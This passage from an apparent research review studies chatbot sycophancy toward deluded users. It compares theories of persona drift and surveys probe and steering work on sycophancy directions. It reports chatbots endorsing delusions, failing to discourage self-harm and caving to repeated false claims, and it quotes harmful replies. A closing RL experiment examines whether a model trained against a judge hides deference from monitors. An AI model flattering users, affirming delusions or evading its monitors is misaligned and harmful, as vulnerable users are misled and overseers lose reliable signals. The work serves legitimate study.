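On this view, the transcript determines how the chatbot replies, so changing its earlier replies should change the next one. If a researcher kept a deluded user's messages but replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with sceptical ones, the next reply should be more sceptical. Its sycophancy reading should also be lower, provided that the vector still works in that context. If the chatbot were instead responding in a fixed way to the user's pressure, its next reply should change much less. *DelusionEval* (2026) offers a related test on text alone. It varies how many earlier messages a chatbot receives and separates the effect of their number from the effect of how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. If the conversation gives the model its role, the earlier behaviour should matter more than the number of messages.

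If this view is right, the first reply should show little sycophancy unless the opening message already gives the model a flattering role. Later in the conversation, readings along the sycophancy and persona directions should change quickly when the framing changes, for example when the user asks the model to criticise its earlier replies. Readings on questions unrelated to the delusion should stay normal throughout.

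The Assistant Axis reading should depend on the role the model plays. It should fall when the model plays an awakened machine or a spiritual guide, and stay near its default level when the model plays a loyal research assistant to a misunderstood genius, even if the model endorses users' delusions equally often in both cases.

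## Does the shift build up or follow the latest message?

The persona-drift, approval-disposition and context-role accounts differ on how much a conversation's history affects the model's replies. If the model's persona drifts, a late reply should depend partly on how far the persona had moved before the user's latest message. If the model has a constant disposition to please, history affects the reply only by shaping what the user says now. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot fits this account exactly, since it responds only to the opinion the user has just stated. If the conversation gives the model a role, history has a large effect, though a new framing can undo that effect within a turn or two.

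### What the latest message predicts

To find the cause of low Assistant Axis readings, Lu and colleagues studied 15,000 user messages from their simulated conversations. They used a small Qwen model to turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then predicted the reading of the chatbot's next reply from the embedding using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the readings, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the reading had changed since the previous reply.

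An invented example shows why the two results together are evidence against a slow build-up. Suppose a user asks for a checklist, makes three painful disclosures and then asks for another checklist. The table gives the Assistant Axis reading of each reply in two cases, one where the latest message sets the reading and one where each message shifts the previous reading by 0.5.

| User's message | Latest message sets the reading | Effects of messages add up |
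|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| First disclosure | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Second disclosure | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Third disclosure | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Checklist | 4.0 | 3.0 |

In the middle column, the reading after a disclosure is always 2.0, but the change from the previous reply is −2.0 the first time and zero after that. The message therefore predicts the level well and the change badly. In the last column, a disclosure always lowers the reading by 0.5, but the resulting level is different each time, so the message should predict the change better than the level.

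"Drift" describes the average curve for therapy-like conversations, but it misleadingly suggests that the shift builds up, as in the last column. The regressions look much more like the middle column, where the shift follows the latest message. The curve may have fallen because the simulated users wrote increasingly personal messages and the model's position followed them.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message "rather than where it was before". Their regressions don't quite show this, because neither used the previous reading as a predictor. Predicting each reading from both the latest message and the previous reading would show how much carries over.

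The messages also came from four very different kinds of conversation. An embedding easily distinguishes a question about code from a confession, and the coding conversations had high readings throughout. Part of the 53% to 77% could therefore reflect the subject of the whole conversation rather than anything specific to the latest message. If a conversation stays on one subject, the reading will also change little between replies, and small changes are hard to predict whatever causes them.

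The researchers also caution that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. One of the messages that led to low readings began "You're still hedging", which nobody would write as an opening message. Because a message like this partly reflects the earlier turns, the regression may attribute an effect that took ten turns to develop to the latest message alone.

### A reading that recovers before the behaviour does

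In the insider-trading case, ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen 3 32B's reading back to the Assistant's range, even though the prompt assigning the broker's role was still in the conversation. Questions such as "What is your background?", which required Qwen to invent a past for the broker, lowered the reading. Lu and colleagues describe the case as evidence of an "Assistant attractor", meaning that familiar requests for help bring the default persona back, and say it does not show persona drift.

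Qwen's behaviour recovered less fully than its Assistant Axis reading, since it refused the request about a fake passport in only half of the reruns. Without any jailbreak, the three chatbots in the study gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions. Those questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the broker's role was still influencing Qwen after the reading had returned to normal.

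Something similar could happen in a delusional conversation. A user might ask for a checklist for notifying space agencies of a discovery. Requests like this usually raise the reading, even though this one takes the discovery for granted. The reading might return to normal for that reply while the chatbot continued to treat the delusion as true.

### The same prompts after different histories

Researchers can test whether conversation history has its own effect by keeping the latest message the same and changing what comes before it. Nicholls and colleagues did this with their dialogue about a simulated world. They gave their five models the same prompts after none of the dialogue, after its first 50 turns, or after all 116 turns, and compared the text of the replies.

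By turn 50, the chatbot and the fictional user, Lee, had together come to interpret his experiences as signs of a simulation. By turn 116, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed an emerging consciousness and was helping Lee keep a log of the evidence. Lee now saw himself as a system administrator who could edit reality.

Human raters found that more history tended to make three of the models less safe and the other two safer. If only the latest message mattered, neither change should have occurred. But the improvement in two models also doesn't fit well with the idea that a long delusional conversation simply weakens the assistant persona.

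The longer history differed from the shorter one in content as well as length, so the design can't show whether the models were responding to the number of turns, to Anima or to Lee's growing conviction. The researchers also had no activations to read, because all five models are closed.

*DelusionEval* applies a similar method to real conversations from 18 users who experienced delusions. It takes stretches of up to 20 messages and has a model answer each user message in turn. The model's input is always the original transcript up to that point, without its own earlier answers, so one bad answer can't lead to another. A separate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation.

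They estimated that every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of affectionate or intimate behaviour by about 6. These estimates account for how often the original chatbot had behaved the same way. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time with 350 extra messages, up from 30.0%. They could not distinguish the effect on sycophancy from zero.

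If the delusional replies came from a growing tendency to please the user, sycophancy should probably have risen too. But "delusional behaviour" is a broad category in this study. In the main test, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of replies to conversations chosen for that behaviour, but brought up metaphysical themes in 41.1% of replies to conversations chosen for those themes. The 4-point rise in delusional behaviour could therefore be mostly mystical language.

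The estimate also shares a weakness with the regression on the Assistant Axis. Only messages late in a long conversation have a long history, and users may write different things by then. Some of the apparent effect of history could therefore come from the latest message.

### Evidence from conversations that escalate

Two other studies let the conversation develop and looked at when the model failed. *Lost in Delusion* put six models through 16-turn conversations with matched pairs of simulated users, one deluded and the other only distressed. With deluded users, the judge found some confirmation of the delusion in 41% of turns from Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% of turns from three smaller open models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the figure was below 5%.

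The longer a model had been accepting the user's premises, the less often it directed the user to professional or social support (r = −0.443). Validating the user's emotions did not explain this failure in the same way. The correlation may well reflect build-up, but a constant difference between models could produce a similar one. A model that tends to go along with users would both accept more premises over 16 turns and intervene less often, even if its behavior didn't change during the conversation.

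*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for more ordinary sycophancy, using 500 scenarios. In one, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. A simulated user sent five messages in each conversation, adapting them to the model's replies. Another model then judged the whole conversation, and 94% of the failures it cited came after the first reply.

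This figure is less striking than it seems. Each conversation had five replies, so 80% of failures would come after the first reply if they were spread evenly. The simulated user also followed a plan that supplied arguments or pressure for every turn. One rule forbids abandoning a supported position under pressure, and a model can't break it until it has taken a position. Models in Pulipaka and colleagues' test may have failed late because the later messages were harder to resist. That could happen even if the models responded to each message the same way regardless of what came before.

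Repeating one message removes that difficulty. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers repeatedly made the same false statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model, and some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. A steady build-up should have produced increasing acceptance rather than switching. A fixed response to the message fits better, provided that some of the switching is chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. However, a false statement repeated word for word is quite unlike a delusion that gains new details with every turn.

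### Corrections that fade

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, describes small experiments on why models affirm delusions in conversation. He used simulated users with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model, although most of the interventions involved only Haiku. When he presented claims that a model had affirmed outside the context of the conversation, the model criticised them correctly, so it had the knowledge and ability to see what was wrong with them.

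He then tried to bring this criticism into the conversation. In one version, he told the model on the fourth turn to be honest. In others, he told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or had it assess itself partway through. The model explicitly pushed back each time, but returned to affirming the claims within a few turns, once the simulated user resumed the original line.

Luthra favors the explanation that the model conditions on its own earlier replies, so one correction can't outweigh many turns of validation. He has not tested this, and his results also fit the explanation that the model follows the latest message. When he asked for honesty, that request was the latest message, and the model complied. A few turns later, the latest message was the user's theory again. To separate the two explanations, he could have removed the earlier validating replies and checked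 whether the correction lasted longer.

The comparison with isolated claims is ambiguous too, because presenting a claim separately removes the history and also changes the model's task from answering an excited person to evaluating a paragraph. The same change of task could explain why Gemini dismissed Allan Brooks's theory when he described it in a new conversation.

Luthra also found that removing the emotional and existential content from the user's messages had no clear effect on affirmation. This is somewhat surprising, since emotional disclosures and questions about the model's experience were among the messages that lowered the Assistant Axis reading. Affirmation and distance from the assistant persona may have different causes, but the evidence is weak because he tested only one model with a small sample.

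### Whether the findings conflict

Lu and colleagues' regressions suggest that the latest message matters most, and the replays suggest that history matters as well. Both can be true, partly because the regressions leave 23% to 47% of the variation in the readings unexplained. The regressions also concern a reply's position on the Assistant Axis, while the other studies concern what the reply said. In the insider-trading case, the position did not match the content.

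The difference in length also matters, because the longest conversations in the regression had only 15 turns, or at most 30 messages. At the rate *DelusionEval* estimated for GPT-5.4, 30 messages would raise delusional behaviour by little more than one percentage point. That increase would be very hard to detect, but the effect could become important over the hundreds or thousands of messages in some of the real logs.

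*The Dynamics of Delusion* suggests how a strong, brief influence and a weak, lasting one could act together. Its statistical model of the 19 users' logs estimates how much a message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that later messages will do so. Each influence starts at some strength and decays by a constant factor per turn. The table shows how much one endorsement by the user, or one by the chatbot itself, influences the chatbot, calculated from the paper's average strengths and decay rates.

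| Chatbot turns of decay | Influence of the user's endorsement | Influence of the chatbot's own endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.68 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The user's message has a much larger effect at first, but after two turns the chatbot's own message matters more. The influence of the user's message halves in 0.46 turns, and the influence of the chatbot's message halves in 2.52 turns. Because the chatbot's influence on itself lasts longer, a new endorsement often comes before the effect of the last one has faded, and the effects accumulate. Averaged over all the chatbot's messages, its own history contributed 1.09 to the log-odds of endorsement and the user's messages contributed 0.24.

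The user would cause most of the sudden changes in such a conversation, but the chatbot's earlier replies would do more to explain why the delusion lasted for fifty messages. This would account for Luthra's fading corrections, and it fits the context-role account, in which a chatbot continues the role it has already played.

At least some of this pattern has a simpler explanation, however. If a conversation stays on a delusional subject for an hour, the chatbot's endorsements will cluster in that hour even if none of them influences the next. This clustering could look like self-influence in the statistical model. The researchers note that unobserved causes can make this kind of analysis misleading, and that the labels describe the chatbot's output, not its internal state. The decay rates therefore can't show whether the Assistant Axis reading, or a sycophancy reading, also has a slow component.

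### Holding the last message fixed

Researchers could test this directly by giving an open model the same final message after different conversation histories and recording its activations each time. Llama 3.3 70B would be a good choice because it often confirmed delusions in *Lost in Delusion*, and Lu and colleagues have already computed its Assistant Axis.

The final message has to make sense without any history. It could be, for example, "I think I've found proof that you're conscious, but my sister wants me to see a doctor. Should I go?" The model would receive this message in at least four conditions:

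- with nothing before it
- after 50 turns in which a chatbot endorsed the user's theory
- after the same user messages with sceptical replies from the chatbot
- after 50 turns of help with coding

The coding history is there to separate the effects of length and content. The researcher should take readings at the last token before the reply and over the reply. They should also insert the same honest and flattering replies after every history to check that the directions still distinguish honest replies from flattering ones.

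If the shift depends only on the latest message, the readings should be nearly the same in all four conditions. The sycophancy readings should also be similar if the model has a constant disposition to please, as long as the earlier turns don't add to the pressure on it. If the model's persona drifts, the Assistant Axis reading should be lower wherever the history had already moved the model away from its default. On the context-role account, the chatbot's earlier replies should matter most, so the readings after the endorsing history should differ from those after the sceptical one.

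The last two predictions overlap, since a chatbot that had endorsed the theory would probably already have a low Assistant Axis reading. A fifth history could separate them, in which the model spends 50 turns telling ghost stories in the voice of a ghost. This would lower the reading without any mention of AI consciousness. If distance from the Assistant persona carries over, the model should still be more likely than usual to validate the theory in the final message. If the role matters, the ghost stories should have little effect, because they give the model no part to play in the user's discovery.

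The researcher should also repeat the whole test with a practical final message, such as a request for a packing list. Lu and colleagues' regression implies that the Assistant Axis reading would return almost to normal whatever the history. If it did, but the model still validated the theory as readily as before when the user raised it again, the history would be acting through something the Assistant Axis doesn't measure.

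## Is sycophancy one direction or several?

A sycophancy reading is useful in such an experiment only if a single direction captures the behaviour. A model may have different representations for agreeing with a false claim, praising the user and comforting them. If it does, a flat sycophancy curve could hide one kind of validation rising while another falls.

Suppose a model represents praise and agreement along two perpendicular directions, and a researcher's sycophancy vector lies midway between them. Early in a conversation, the chatbot compliments the user's curiosity but doubts the theory, so its reply scores 5 for praise and 1 for agreement. Fifty turns later, it has dropped the compliments and treats the theory as established, so its reply scores 1 for praise and 5 for agreement. The reading along the sycophancy vector is (5 + 1)/√2, or about 4.2, both times. The unchanged reading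 would seem to support the approval-disposition account, even though the chatbot had stopped doubting the delusion and begun to affirm it.

The usual persona vector for sycophancy probably mixes several behaviors, since the system prompts used to extract it tell the model to flatter and shift its opinions as well as agree. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) gave an early sign that models represent such behaviors separately. It broke down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet into a large number of features and lists separate ones for empathy, sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise.

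### Agreement and praise

The most detailed attempt to separate kinds of sycophancy comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They compare the user's claim with the true answer and with the model's answer. For the sum 18 − 12, which is 6, there are four cases:

| The user claims | The model answers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
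| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

Praise is a separate label for replies that contain an exaggerated compliment, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right. Sincere praise is hard to tell from flattery, so the researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor, whom nobody would sincerely call brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

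They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no view. Otherwise, a model might echo a wrong answer because it couldn't answer the question correctly, not because it was sycophantic. Each behaviour's direction is a difference between mean activations, as with a persona vector.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10 and were nearly at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07), then became somewhat more similar again from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

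A reading therefore depends on the layer it comes from. In early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements looked like genuine ones, compared with 749 in late layers. The token matters even more. At the end of the reply, directions in this model separated the behaviours almost perfectly (AUROC of 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for general facts), but directions fitted two tokens earlier reached only 0.68 and 0.56. Persona vectors usually average over all the tokens of a reply, so they could easily blur a distinction that is clear at the end.

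Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the models with each direction. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the rates of the other two by at most 1.0. Steering was less selective in other cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

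These figures are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they look, because a single direction for agreement in general could have produced much the same result. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim in the test and almost no false ones. So genuine agreement couldn't rise when the researchers steered the model toward sycophantic agreement, and sycophantic agreement could barely fall when they steered it away from genuine agreement.

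A harder test, which avoids most of this problem, used questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver airport. The unsteered model agreed with users' misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and correctly agreed with true claims in 6.2%. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and agreement with true claims by 0.1. Steering towards genuine agreement raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. Steering seems to affect the two kinds of agreement separately, though the effects are small.

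The sycophantic and genuine directions also had different effects in multi-turn conversations where the user relied on a false assumption. When fitted to those conversations, the sycophantic direction made Qwen give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, and the genuine direction 0.02 turns earlier. Their effects on how often Qwen changed its position were closer, at 0.14 and 0.10 extra reversals respectively.

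Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" successfully with a single vector, which could happen even if the kinds are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a difference between averages overlaps with every behaviour mixed into the examples, so it can shift several at once. *Playing Devil's Advocate* found that role vectors can also lower sycophancy, even though they weren't built from sycophantic examples.

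Behaviours with separate directions can still occur together. The researchers varied praise and correctness independently, which is the right way to test whether a model represents them separately. But a real chatbot may praise and agree in the same reply, and then the readings along both directions would rise.

### Facts and opinions

Agreement may itself divide further, into giving way on facts and giving way on opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the factual cases, the user makes a false claim, for example that the Nile flows into Lake Victoria, and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion cases, the user gives an opinion, such as "mathematics is too abstract to be worth learning", and the assistant disagrees or takes a more neutral view. The user then pushes back with one of ten phrases,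 such as "That's not correct", and the model under study writes the next reply. That reply counts as sycophantic if it accepts the user's claim or adopts the user's opinion.

For each kind of sycophancy and each model, the researchers selected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies and balanced the two sets by length. They trained a probe on one kind and tested it on both kinds.

| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on factual cases | AUROC on opinion cases |
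|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion cases | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion cases | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, a probe for either factual or opinion sycophancy works nearly as well on the other. In Llama, it loses much of its accuracy, and the factual probe does little better than chance on opinions. The steering vectors for the two kinds were also much more alike in Gemma, where their cosine similarity was +0.84 (an angle of about 33 degrees), than in Llama, where it was −0.11 (close to a right angle). The factual vector changed Gemma's opinion sycophancy as much as the opinion vector did. In Llama, the opinion vector shifted opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points and the factual vector by only 19.

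Sycophancy may therefore be one direction in some models and several in others, and a researcher can't assume that a vector that works for one model will work for another. Llama 3.3 70B looked like a good choice for the experiment with a fixed final message, but if it resembles its smaller relative, a vector built from factual quizzes could miss cases where the model endorses a user's view of the world.

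Sycophancy may appear as one direction in Gemma partly because its sycophantic replies share similar wording. Baez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of the replies, and it reached 0.97 on Gemma's factual cases and 0.91 on its opinion cases, almost as good as the probes. One reply that gives in on a factual question begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and one about museum curation begins "You're right to push back." A direction that tracks this sort of phrase would transfer well between factual and opinion cases. The word classifier did worse on Llama (0.88 and 0.84), so Llama's activations contained somewhat more information than the text.

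The two behaviours can also differ in frequency even when they share a direction. Among the replies that clearly gave way or clearly held firm, Gemma gave way on 74% of factual cases and 26% of opinion cases. Llama, whose directions are more distinct, gave way on 34% and 44%.

Other work suggests that models can use the same components for different kinds of agreement but represent each kind along a different direction. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that mattered most for agreeing with false claims overlapped heavily with those that mattered for agreeing with contested opinions. But the heads made different contributions to the residual stream in the two cases. In five models, the direction for opinions was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual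 error, with an absolute cosine below 0.14.

How the user applies pressure also matters. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the user named a wrong answer, a group of early attention heads carried that opinion forward, and mostly the same heads did so regardless of the user's phrasing. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different group of heads suppressed the model's original answer. The users in Vennemeyer and colleagues' main tests state a claim, whereas the final message in Baez and colleagues' conversations only rejects the assistant's reply. The two studies may therefore have measured partly different processes under the same name.

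### A direction for agreement in general

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, reports a result that seems to contradict the claim that sycophantic agreement can be steered in isolation. Buchan gave Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. The prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual chat and asked whether it agreed. On seven topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with most users whichever side they took. On plain matters of fact, such as whether the Earth is flat or round, it almost never endorsed the false side.

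Buchan pushed the model towards disagreement using the difference between its average activations before replies that agreed and replies that disagreed. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but the model also became less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened. Agreement with correct claims fell by 14% where it had started at a similar level.

Testing only false claims would have missed this side effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. The side effect also depended on the prompt. With a weaker push, agreement with correct facts fell by 3% under the casual prompt and by 30% under a neutral one.

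Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement occupied different regions of activation space. But his steering direction overlapped almost equally with both, so it couldn't isolate either one.

Much of the disagreement with Vennemeyer and colleagues could come from how each study built its directions. As an invented example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation records whether a reply agrees with the user, and the second records whether its answer is false. An early layer encodes only the agreement.

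| Reply | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | (4, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Genuine agreement | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Correct disagreement | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |

Vennemeyer and colleagues compare each behaviour with everything else. If the four cases are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is its activation minus the average of the other three. The direction for genuine agreement is calculated the same way. In the early layer, both directions are (2.7, 0), so their cosine is 1. In the later layer, they are (2.7, 2.7) and (2.7, −2.7), so their cosine is 0. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a pattern close to this.

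Buchan compares all agreement with all disagreement. In the later layer, the difference is (4, 2) − (0, 2) = (4, 0), and both kinds of agreement have the same projection onto it. The same activations can therefore yield two separate directions with one method and a single general agreement direction with the other.

The example also shows that a model could have two nearly perpendicular directions without a dedicated representation of sycophancy. Representations of agreement and of falsehood would be enough. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception, but Pandey found substantial overlap between agreeing with a false claim and stating a falsehood, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 depending on the model.

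Lampinen and colleagues found that Gemma's factuality reading reversed for questions about chakras after a long conversation on the subject. If a direction for sycophantic agreement depends on the model representing an answer as false, an endorsement late in a delusional conversation might be classified as genuine agreement. Measured sycophancy would then fall just as the chatbot began to endorse the delusion fully, though nobody has tested this.

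The studies also differ in layer and timing. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that their two agreement directions coincided in early layers. Layer can't fully explain the different results, though, because Buchan's vector was also unspecific at layer 16. Buchan took his readings before the model had written anything, while Vennemeyer and colleagues took theirs at the end of a finished reply. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy, warns that a direction taken from before a reply may not match one taken from the reply's tokens.

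The choice of topics may matter most, because Buchan's sycophantic topics were nearly all matters of taste, which have no known correct answer for the model to abandon, whereas his comparison topics were established facts. The regions he found could therefore differ because tea and the moon landing are different subjects. His method also relied on yes-or-no answers, so the vector may partly represent the word "yes". *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) addresses a similar risk by repeating its multiple-choice test with the options reversed.

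Researchers may also find no direction at all, as *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports for giving way under pressure.

### Sycophancy as a mixture of traits

Another proposal divides sycophancy by motive: people may agree because they are warm, because they want something, or because they fear an argument. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, suggest that a sycophancy vector might be a sum of vectors for personality traits, such as high flexibility with low fairness. In their first measurements, on four models of at most 3 billion parameters, sycophancy had the highest cosine similarity with extraversion. They had not yet tested whether adding trait vectors together produces sycophancy.

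In *Gotta Catch them all*, the same three researchers prompted Gemma 2 9B to agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. A probe separated the three conditions perfectly from layer 14 onwards, although a judge reading the text identified the right one only 58% of the time. A probe still separated them with 97% accuracy when the motive came only from the situation, with no instruction about character. All three shared one dominant direction and differed in smaller components, which would explain why a single vector can shift all three together.

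Without a sycophantic prompt, the model's activations were closest to those from the conflict-avoiding condition in 85% of cases, while its text most often resembled text from the approval-seeking condition. This doesn't justify the paper's inference that training makes models conflict-avoidant by default, because one of the three conditions had to be nearest and the unprompted activations also formed their own cluster. The result does add to the doubts about whether "approval" is the right word for a constant disposition.

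### Comfort and accepted premises

Nearly all of these datasets consist of checkable facts or stated opinions, but sycophancy toward a deluded user often takes other forms. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests how models protect a user's self-image, defines two relevant behaviours. Emotional validation means reassuring the user and offering empathy. Accepting the framing means adopting a question's assumptions without challenge, as when someone who was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless and the model gives tips. Vennemeyer and colleagues count both as kinds of sycophancy but exclude them from their study because agreement and praise are easier to define cleanly.

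Comparing replies with a true answer would miss many cases of sycophancy in real logs. In one exchange from *DelusionEval*, a user asks for a more optimistic valuation of a portfolio of inventions, saying they are a great salesman. Claude Opus 4 offers to "remove the guardrails" and pitches one item with the line "We broke RSA before quantum did", a reference to a widely used form of encryption. The user asked for a valuation, and the reply is harmful because it treats the inventions as real. In another exchange, a user notices that a remembered event never happened. Grok 4 tells them "you caught it with perfect clarity", then explains the false memory as a vision from outside the shared timeline. That reply praises the user, agrees with them and accepts their premise.

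The affirmation code in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers both praise for ideas and emotional reassurance without praise. The high rate of affirmation in those logs therefore doesn't show how much was comfort and how much was endorsement.

The difference between kindness and endorsement matters because comfort can be good. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise *ELEPHANT*'s validation score because it flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. A vector trained on such labels would also give a high score when a chatbot kindly told a frightened user to see a doctor. With delusions, though, a reply can easily mix kindness with endorsement. *Lost in Delusion* gives the example of a user who believes that self-harm serves a spiritual purpose, where a reply can sound deeply supportive while following the logic of the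 belief.

There is some evidence that emotional support and independence of judgement can vary separately in what models write. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that tailoring a model to its user made it more emotionally supportive, while the effect on its independence of judgement depended on the role it was playing.

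The closest work on model activations studies empathy in ordinary peer support. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built separate directions for reacting to someone's feelings, interpreting their situation and asking them to say more. In three models, the interpretation direction pointed partly against the other two, with cosines from −0.25 to −0.53. Steering a model to ask more questions made it acknowledge feelings less. A chatbot would probably reinforce a delusion through interpretation, since that involves telling people what their experiences mean. A single measure of empathy could therefore stay constant while the chatbot moved from sympathizing with someone to explaining their experiences.

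Ha and colleagues also found that telling a model to adopt a persona substantially changed its empathy scores, but only about 3% of the resulting shift in activations (measured by squared length) lay within the space spanned by the three directions. If a chatbot became more validating because its persona changed, these directions might therefore capture very little of the change. The researchers removed posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm and did not study delusions, so how the directions behave in a crisis is unknown.

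No published study appears to have built separate directions for comforting a deluded user and for accepting the delusion. Vennemeyer and colleagues' design could be adapted for it. Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending signals through the street lights. A researcher could write replies that vary the two behaviours independently:

| | Accepts the premise | Questions the premise |
|---|---|---|
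| Comforts the user | "That must be frightening. The signals are probably getting stronger." | "That must be frightening. I don't think the lights are carrying signals." |
| Does not comfort the user | "The signals are probably getting stronger." | "I don't think the lights are carrying signals." |

Subtracting one row's mean activation from the other's would give a direction for comfort, and doing the same with the columns would give one for accepting the premise. The replies would need to cover many delusions and wordings, or the second direction might only detect phrases such as "I don't think".

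The two readings might well change differently over a long conversation. A chatbot could be equally comforting throughout while accepting more of the delusion as the conversation went on. The approval-disposition account would then describe the comfort, but persona drift or the role supplied by the conversation would have to explain the growing acceptance.

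## Do the readings match what the model says?

Even a vector for one well-defined kind of sycophancy is useful only if its readings follow the model's behaviour. A curve that rises while the replies become more honest, or stays flat while they increasingly endorse a delusion, would mislead anyone comparing the three accounts.

A reading may not show anything that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. A model computes each activation from the text up to that token, so for a given model the readings contain no information that isn't in the transcript. A reading can still help if it shows something that people overlook, or if it is available before the model has finished its reply.

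### A judge and a vector that disagree

Researchers usually check a sycophancy vector by comparing its readings with the verdicts of a second language model that judges the text. One training experiment tested whether the two measures still agree after a model has learned to avoid the judge's criticism.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the sycophancy vector was the one at layer 20 that had steered it successfully. The researcher took 1,000 science questions, reduced each to two options, and had the user say "I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by the wrong one. The model explained its reasoning briefly and chose an answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it in one of three ways:

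- one point for a correct answer
- one point for a correct answer, minus the judge's score for deference to the user (0 to 100) divided by 100
- the same, minus the sycophancy projection as well, in standard deviations from the untrained model's average

The researcher ran the second version twice with different random seeds and tested each trained model on 200 new questions. The table shows the changes from the untrained model.

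| Reward | Correct answers | Judge's deference score | Sycophancy projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +3.5 points | −2.97 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Correctness and judge, first run | +5.0 points | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Correctness and judge, second run | +8.0 points | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Correctness, judge and projection | +0.5 points | −1.69 (not significant) | −2.76 |

In both runs, when the reward included the judge's score, the judge found less deference and the projection rose. The rises are statistically reliable but very small, the larger being about 13% of the standard deviation of the untrained model's readings.

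One worrying explanation is that the model had learned to hide its deference, writing independent-sounding text while its internal processing stayed sycophantic. To test this, the researcher took the reading in the untrained model as it processed the first trained model's answers. The reading rose by 0.32, compared with 0.29 in the trained model. Because the two models responded to the text almost identically, the increase came from the wording. Something about the new answers made the judge rate them as less deferential while slightly raising the reading along the sycophancy vector.

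The judge and the vector measured slightly different things. The judge scored how far the model's reasoning accepted the user's stated belief, while the vector came from prompts that also asked for praise and flattery. If the trained model deferred less but became a little friendlier, the two measures could both be right. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened. The researcher had also tried a judge that scored flattery and validation, but it gave these short factual answers very low scores.

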